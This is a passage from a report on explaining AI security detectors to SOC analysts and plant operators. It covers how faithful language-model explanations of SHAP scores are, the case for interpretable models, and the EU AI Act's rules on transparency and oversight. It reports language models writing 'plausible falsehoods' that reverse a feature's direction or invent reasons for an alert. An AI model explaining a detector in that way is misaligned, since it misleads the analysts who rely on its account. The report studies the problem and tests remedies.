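| GPT-4 | No | 40% | 96% | 78% |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 80% | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 3 | No | 26% | 84% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | Yes | 36% | 100% | 90% |

The context helped considerably, and newer language models may do better still. *PAIEL*, by Kaneko, Okada and colleagues, also adds protocol knowledge and context, here to explain raw network packets. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts found the results more accurate and actionable than a language model's ordinary output.

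However, the language models in the eX-NIDS test had no information about why the detector had flagged each connection. They produced plausible arguments for its verdict, which may have had nothing to do with how the detector reached it. Every connection in the test was also malicious. Most alerts in a SOC are false, and for those the same request would probably produce an argument for an attack that never happened.

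One of the published examples also contains an error that neither version mentions. The record gives a duration of about 71 minutes, but it also lists 1,247 bytes sent at an average of 200,000 bits a second, which would take about 0.05 seconds. The long duration is almost certainly a fault in the data, yet both explanations treat it as suspicious, and the version with added context describes it as a possible sign of unauthorised access.

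Correct context can also mislead if an explanation presents it as the model's reason. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave GPT-4o mini information about students' health and told it that the prediction model had not used it. GPT-4o mini still mentioned poor health in 28% of its explanations for students who had it, and nearly half of those mentions claimed that health affected the outcome. A security explanation could similarly present an address's bad reputation as the detector's reason. The analyst would want to know about the reputation, but under a separate heading from the detector's reasons.

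### Does the text stay true to the scores?

Van den Bulck and colleagues gave five language models the top three SHAP features for 400 unfavourable predictions about credit, jobs and education. They then checked each feature's stated value, direction (whether it pushed the prediction up or down) and rank.

| Language model | Correct values | Correct directions | Correct ranks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
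| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 86% of the wrong directions, the text presented a feature that counted against the unfavourable prediction as a reason for it. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". In one dataset, having one to five years' work experience lowered an employee's predicted risk of leaving. GPT-4o mini described it as raising the risk in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because it associated longer experience with more commitment. When all three features counted against the prediction, some language models invented a reason for it.

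This kind of error would be especially harmful in triage. In the port-scan table near the start, only the amount of data received lowered the score. An analyst looking for reasons to doubt the alert would want to see that feature, but a plausible, false explanation would present it as further evidence of an attack.

Even the most accurate language model got about one direction in 70 wrong. If the same rate applied to security data, a shift with 400 alerts and three features per alert would have about 17 errors. A plant that can't send data to an outside provider may have to run a small language model itself, and the two small ones in this test made far more errors.

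Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) uses a language model to extract each feature's value, direction and rank from the text. Ordinary code then compares these with the SHAP table and sends any mismatches back for a rewrite. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this removed 90% of the unfaithful texts after three rounds. The extraction step can also make mistakes, but in an earlier test, reported in *How good is my story?* (2024), it wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts.

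These checks assume the SHAP table is correct, so they can't detect a wrong attribution. They also add delay because they require more calls to a language model. A simpler option is a fixed sentence template with blanks for the feature, value and direction. The result reads less naturally, but correctly written code can't reverse a score because it seems counterintuitive.

### The case for models that people can read

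All of these explanations leave the original model unchanged. In a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for replacing it. She reasons that an explanation that matched the model completely would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs, and the user can't tell which.

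Rudin also disputes that accurate models usually have to be complex. She argues that simple and complex models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. If many different models fit the data well, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The login model supports her argument. A rule based on two facts, whether a run of attempts failed and whether the country is new, reproduces all eight of the model's verdicts at a threshold of 0.50. An analyst can read and check this rule without LIME or SHAP. But the rule doesn't provide a score for sorting the queue, and an attacker who learned it would know what to avoid.

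A defender of SHAP could answer that it was never meant to replace the model. It divides one score among the features, and an incomplete description can still be correct. The defender could also point out that some tasks have no obvious short rule. The Android detector discussed earlier read up to 520,000 features from an app's raw instructions, and a person could not easily choose a few that separate malware from ordinary software. Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful features, which many SOC and plant detectors use.

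### Simple models on security data

*Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares models on UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network traffic. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was 95.3% accurate, compared with 89.6% for a single tree. The single tree is easier to read, but it has a serious drawback in that it would miss 113 of every 1,000 attacks, compared with 39 for the forest.

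This is a weak test of Rudin's claim, though, because the tree was up to 15 levels deep. A tree of that depth can have more than 32,000 leaves, and an analyst might have to follow 15 conditions to understand one alert. The comparison included no short rule list or points-based score of the kind Rudin has in mind, and it did not repeat the test on other data, so it can't show how much accuracy a carefully designed simple model would lose.

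The same paper reports that adjusting thresholds with the help of LIME and SHAP cut false positives from 18% to 6%. But the forest's reported precision and attack-detection rate imply a false-positive rate of only about 3% to 5%, depending on the mix of traffic, so the 18% starting figure is hard to explain. The study also used predefined rules in place of human analysts and did not compare the method with ordinary threshold tuning.

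A more complex model isn't always more accurate. In the power-system test by Nanduri and colleagues, a random forest was slightly more accurate than the neural network (99.7% against 99.0%). Neither model is easy to interpret, but Shapley values can be computed exactly for the forest.

A readable model can still need explaining. Houssel and colleagues cite an experiment on an intrusion detector made of decision trees. People who read a language model's explanations scored 39.5% higher on a quiz about the detector's decisions than people who read the rules. The experiment didn't rigorously check whether the explanations were correct.

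### Physical rules in a plant

Industrial processes offer another kind of readable model, because engineers already know many of the relationships between components. For a tank with straight sides,

expected change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area

Suppose the tank has an area of 1 square metre, an inflow of 2.4 cubic metres an hour and an outflow of 1.2. The level should rise by 20 millimetres in a minute. If the sensor instead shows a fall of 10 millimetres, its reading is 30 millimetres lower than the flows imply. The alarm can display these figures, and the operator can check the calculation.

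The rule narrows the problem to the tank, its level sensor and two flow meters. It can't distinguish a leak from a faulty sensor or falsified data, and an attacker who changes the level and flow readings consistently would satisfy it. Engineers also need to set a tolerance for measurement noise and write rules for each part of the plant, and a rule for a chemical reaction is harder to write than one for a tank.

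In Fung's tests on attacked plants, the simple statistical detectors caught more manipulations than the neural networks but were worse at locating them, probably because they didn't model how components affect one another. A physical rule includes those relationships explicitly, so it might locate faults better, but Fung's team didn't test one. A plant could use such rules where engineers understand the process well and a learned detector elsewhere. Only the learned detector's alarms would then need a separate explanation.

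## What do laws and official guidance require?

The European Union's AI Act requires that the people overseeing AI systems it classes as high-risk can interpret a system's output, understand its limits and override it. The Act does not require feature attributions or name any explanation method. Some detectors in waterworks and power grids will probably count as high-risk, but tools used solely for cybersecurity will not. The high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027.

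The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it in their work. If a waterworks buys a detector, the vendor is the provider and the waterworks is the deployer. A waterworks that builds its own detector is both provider and deployer.

### When a plant's detector is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

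The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency or convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling a detector "operator assistance".

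The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) list six safety functions. The first is detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, and its example is AI that detects abnormal behaviour in the infrastructure's operation. Many of the anomaly detectors in this report fit that example.

Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk under point 2 only if a member state has identified its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. This condition could exclude many smaller plants. If two waterworks run the same detector, the high-risk rules might apply to only one. The vendor doesn't need to know which one, because a critical entity can demand compliance in its purchase contract without revealing its status.

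These guidelines may still change. The European Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition took effect. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Grid detectors on both sides of the line

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples for each sector. Several of them resemble the detectors discussed earlier.

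| Use of AI | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes | It is a safety component |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on stability or shutdown | Yes | None given |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the information for a decision |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several |
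| Robots that patrol a heating plant | No | They detect problems but can't act on them |
| Monitoring a grid's network traffic for intrusions | No | It serves only cybersecurity |

The second and third examples are hard to tell apart because in both, software finds an anomaly and a person decides what to do. The person's role shouldn't affect the classification, since the Commission's draft states that human involvement has no effect on whether a use falls under Annex III. The reason for excluding the robots also conflicts with the draft's first safety function, which is monitoring and detection.

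For the outage warning, the Commission adds that a false warning would not cause an outage. It doesn't discuss a missed warning, which could matter more if operators depend on the tool. Under the draft, however, assessors should consider whether a separate backup system could prevent the harm. A plant whose conventional alarms and automatic shutdown work independently of the AI therefore has a better case that the AI is not high-risk.

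A provider can also claim an exemption for a listed use, for example if the system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A system does not qualify just because a person must approve each output. Splitting the software into parts does not exempt it either, because under the draft, AI components count as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision. A language model that turns a detector's SHAP scores into sentences would probably be assessed together with the detector.

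### Why most SOC tools fall outside

The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, distinguish safety components from cybersecurity components. The European Commission reads recital 55 to mean that AI used solely for cybersecurity can't be a safety component of critical infrastructure. The Commission's examples include tools that detect unauthorised access, flag suspicious e-mail addresses or run decoy systems to attract attackers. Most of the malware classifiers and network detectors described earlier would therefore fall outside point 2, even in a power company's SOC.

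If a vendor sells a plant an anomaly detector to protect people and equipment as well as to catch attackers, the detector is not "solely" for cybersecurity. It also has a safety purpose and could be high-risk.

Providers and deployers of AI systems, including those used in SOCs and plants, must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account what staff already know and where they use the system. The Omnibus softened this duty, and employers don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A sensible measure would be to teach analysts the difference between "unusual" and "malicious", which some of the Navy analysts didn't grasp.

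### When the rules start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

| System | Rules apply from |
| --- | --- |
| High-risk under Annex III, including critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
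| Already in use before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Already in use and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The exception for existing systems could last a long time. If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a detector before December 2027, it can keep selling units of the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A plant could therefore buy a detector in 2030 that has never had to comply.

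This exception is harder to apply to machine-learning models because maintainers may retrain them every week or month. The Omnibus refers to significant changes in "design" but doesn't specify whether routine retraining counts. Replacing the model with a different type seems more likely to count than retraining it on last month's data.

### What providers must tell deployers

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, the provider must ensure "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which leaves the form of explanation open.

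The system must come with clear and complete instructions for use that cover its intended purpose, its accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help to explain the output and include information that helps deployers interpret it, but both are required only "where applicable".

The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, lists explainability techniques as one way to help meet these points. A provider could therefore use SHAP, but Article 13 does not require it. A provider that supplied SHAP charts would presumably have to explain how to read them, including what background data the software uses.

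The delayed technical standards could still set more specific expectations. The Commission must also publish guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include those on transparency and oversight.

### What the people in charge must be able to do

Article 14 covers human oversight. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

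1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour.
2. Remain aware of automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The third item comes closest to a requirement for explanations. It directs providers to take into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Such tools include feature rankings, confidence estimates, plots of expected and actual readings, and models simple enough to read directly. The goal is for the person to interpret the output *correctly*, so displaying a chart is not enough on its own.

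The Act mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, which includes an alarm with a ranked list of sensors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that providers must enable awareness of the bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy this modest requirement, but an operator who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong verdict during a busy shift. Explanations could even work against the provision's aim if they raise confidence more than accuracy, as in the fraud studies.

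The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A detector that closes valves by itself needs stronger controls than one that only sounds an alarm. Providers can build the measures into the product or specify measures, such as a second check before a shutdown, for the deployer to carry out.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that deployers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system in the workplace.

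### No right to an explanation for customers

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision that seriously affects them based on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. However, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right excludes systems listed under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. A household that lost its water supply because a detector led the utility to close a main could not use this article to demand an explanation, though other laws might entitle it to one.

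Even without the exclusion, Article 86 would do little to help operators, because it gives people affected by a decision an explanation from the deployer after the decision is made. Articles 13 and 14 determine what operators can expect to see on their screens.

### Aviation, nuclear power and voluntary guidance

Point 2 doesn't list air traffic control. The Act influences civil aviation mostly through that sector's own rules. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts various aviation rules on AI safety components. Those requirements include interpretable output and human oversight, but what controllers receive will depend on how the aviation rules apply them.

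The European Commission's draft also leaves out AI safety components used in nuclear energy production, which other EU law covers. Components in the purely electrical parts of a nuclear plant could still fall under point 2. The draft makes no such exception for coal and gas plants, so a detector at a plant like Boxberg could be high-risk if it met the other conditions.

In December 2025, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and partner agencies published guidance on AI in operational technology. It creates no legal duties, but it encourages plant owners to educate staff about the risks of AI, test models continuously and keep people overseeing them.

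### One plant alarm under the rules

Suppose a city's water utility, which its government has identified as a critical entity, buys a new detector in 2028 to prevent dangerous pressure failures. One night the pressure in a main falls while the pumps appear to be running normally. The detector raises an alarm with a score of 0.92, compared with a background average of 0.20. A SHAP chart credits the pressure sensor with +0.45, a flow meter with +0.20 and the pump speed with +0.07. (The case and figures are invented.)

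The operator can wait, send someone to inspect the main, or close a valve, which would cut off part of the city. The next table lists what the rules would probably require and how much of that the chart provides.

| Requirement | What the utility would need for this alarm | What the SHAP chart adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct interpretation | The meaning of 0.92, the alarm threshold and instructions for reading the chart | The readings that raised the score |
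| Capabilities and limits | Tested accuracy, and known weaknesses such as faulty or falsified sensors | Nothing |
| Awareness of automation bias | Training, and perhaps an independent pressure reading before anyone closes the valve | Nothing, and it may increase confidence |
| Power to override | A named operator with authority to reject the alarm, and a procedure for doing so | Nothing |
| Safe stop | A way to switch off the detector while conventional alarms keep working | Nothing |
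| Records | Logs that the utility keeps for at least six months | A useful addition if the software saves it |

The safe-stop requirement applies to the AI system, not the waterworks. If the detector only sounds alarms, switching it off may be enough, as long as the older alarms don't depend on it. If it could also close the valve automatically, the provider would have to make sure that stopping the detector while the valve was closing didn't leave the valve in a dangerous position.

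The chart helps with only part of the first requirement. As in the earlier tank example, the scores can't distinguish a real event from a failed or falsified sensor, so the instructions should warn operators not to treat a score of +0.45 as evidence of a burst.

The utility might also comply without SHAP. A screen plotting actual against expected pressure, with the alarm limit marked, could let a trained operator interpret the alarm correctly. The provider would still have to document the detector's accuracy and weaknesses, and the utility would still need someone on shift with the authority to override it.
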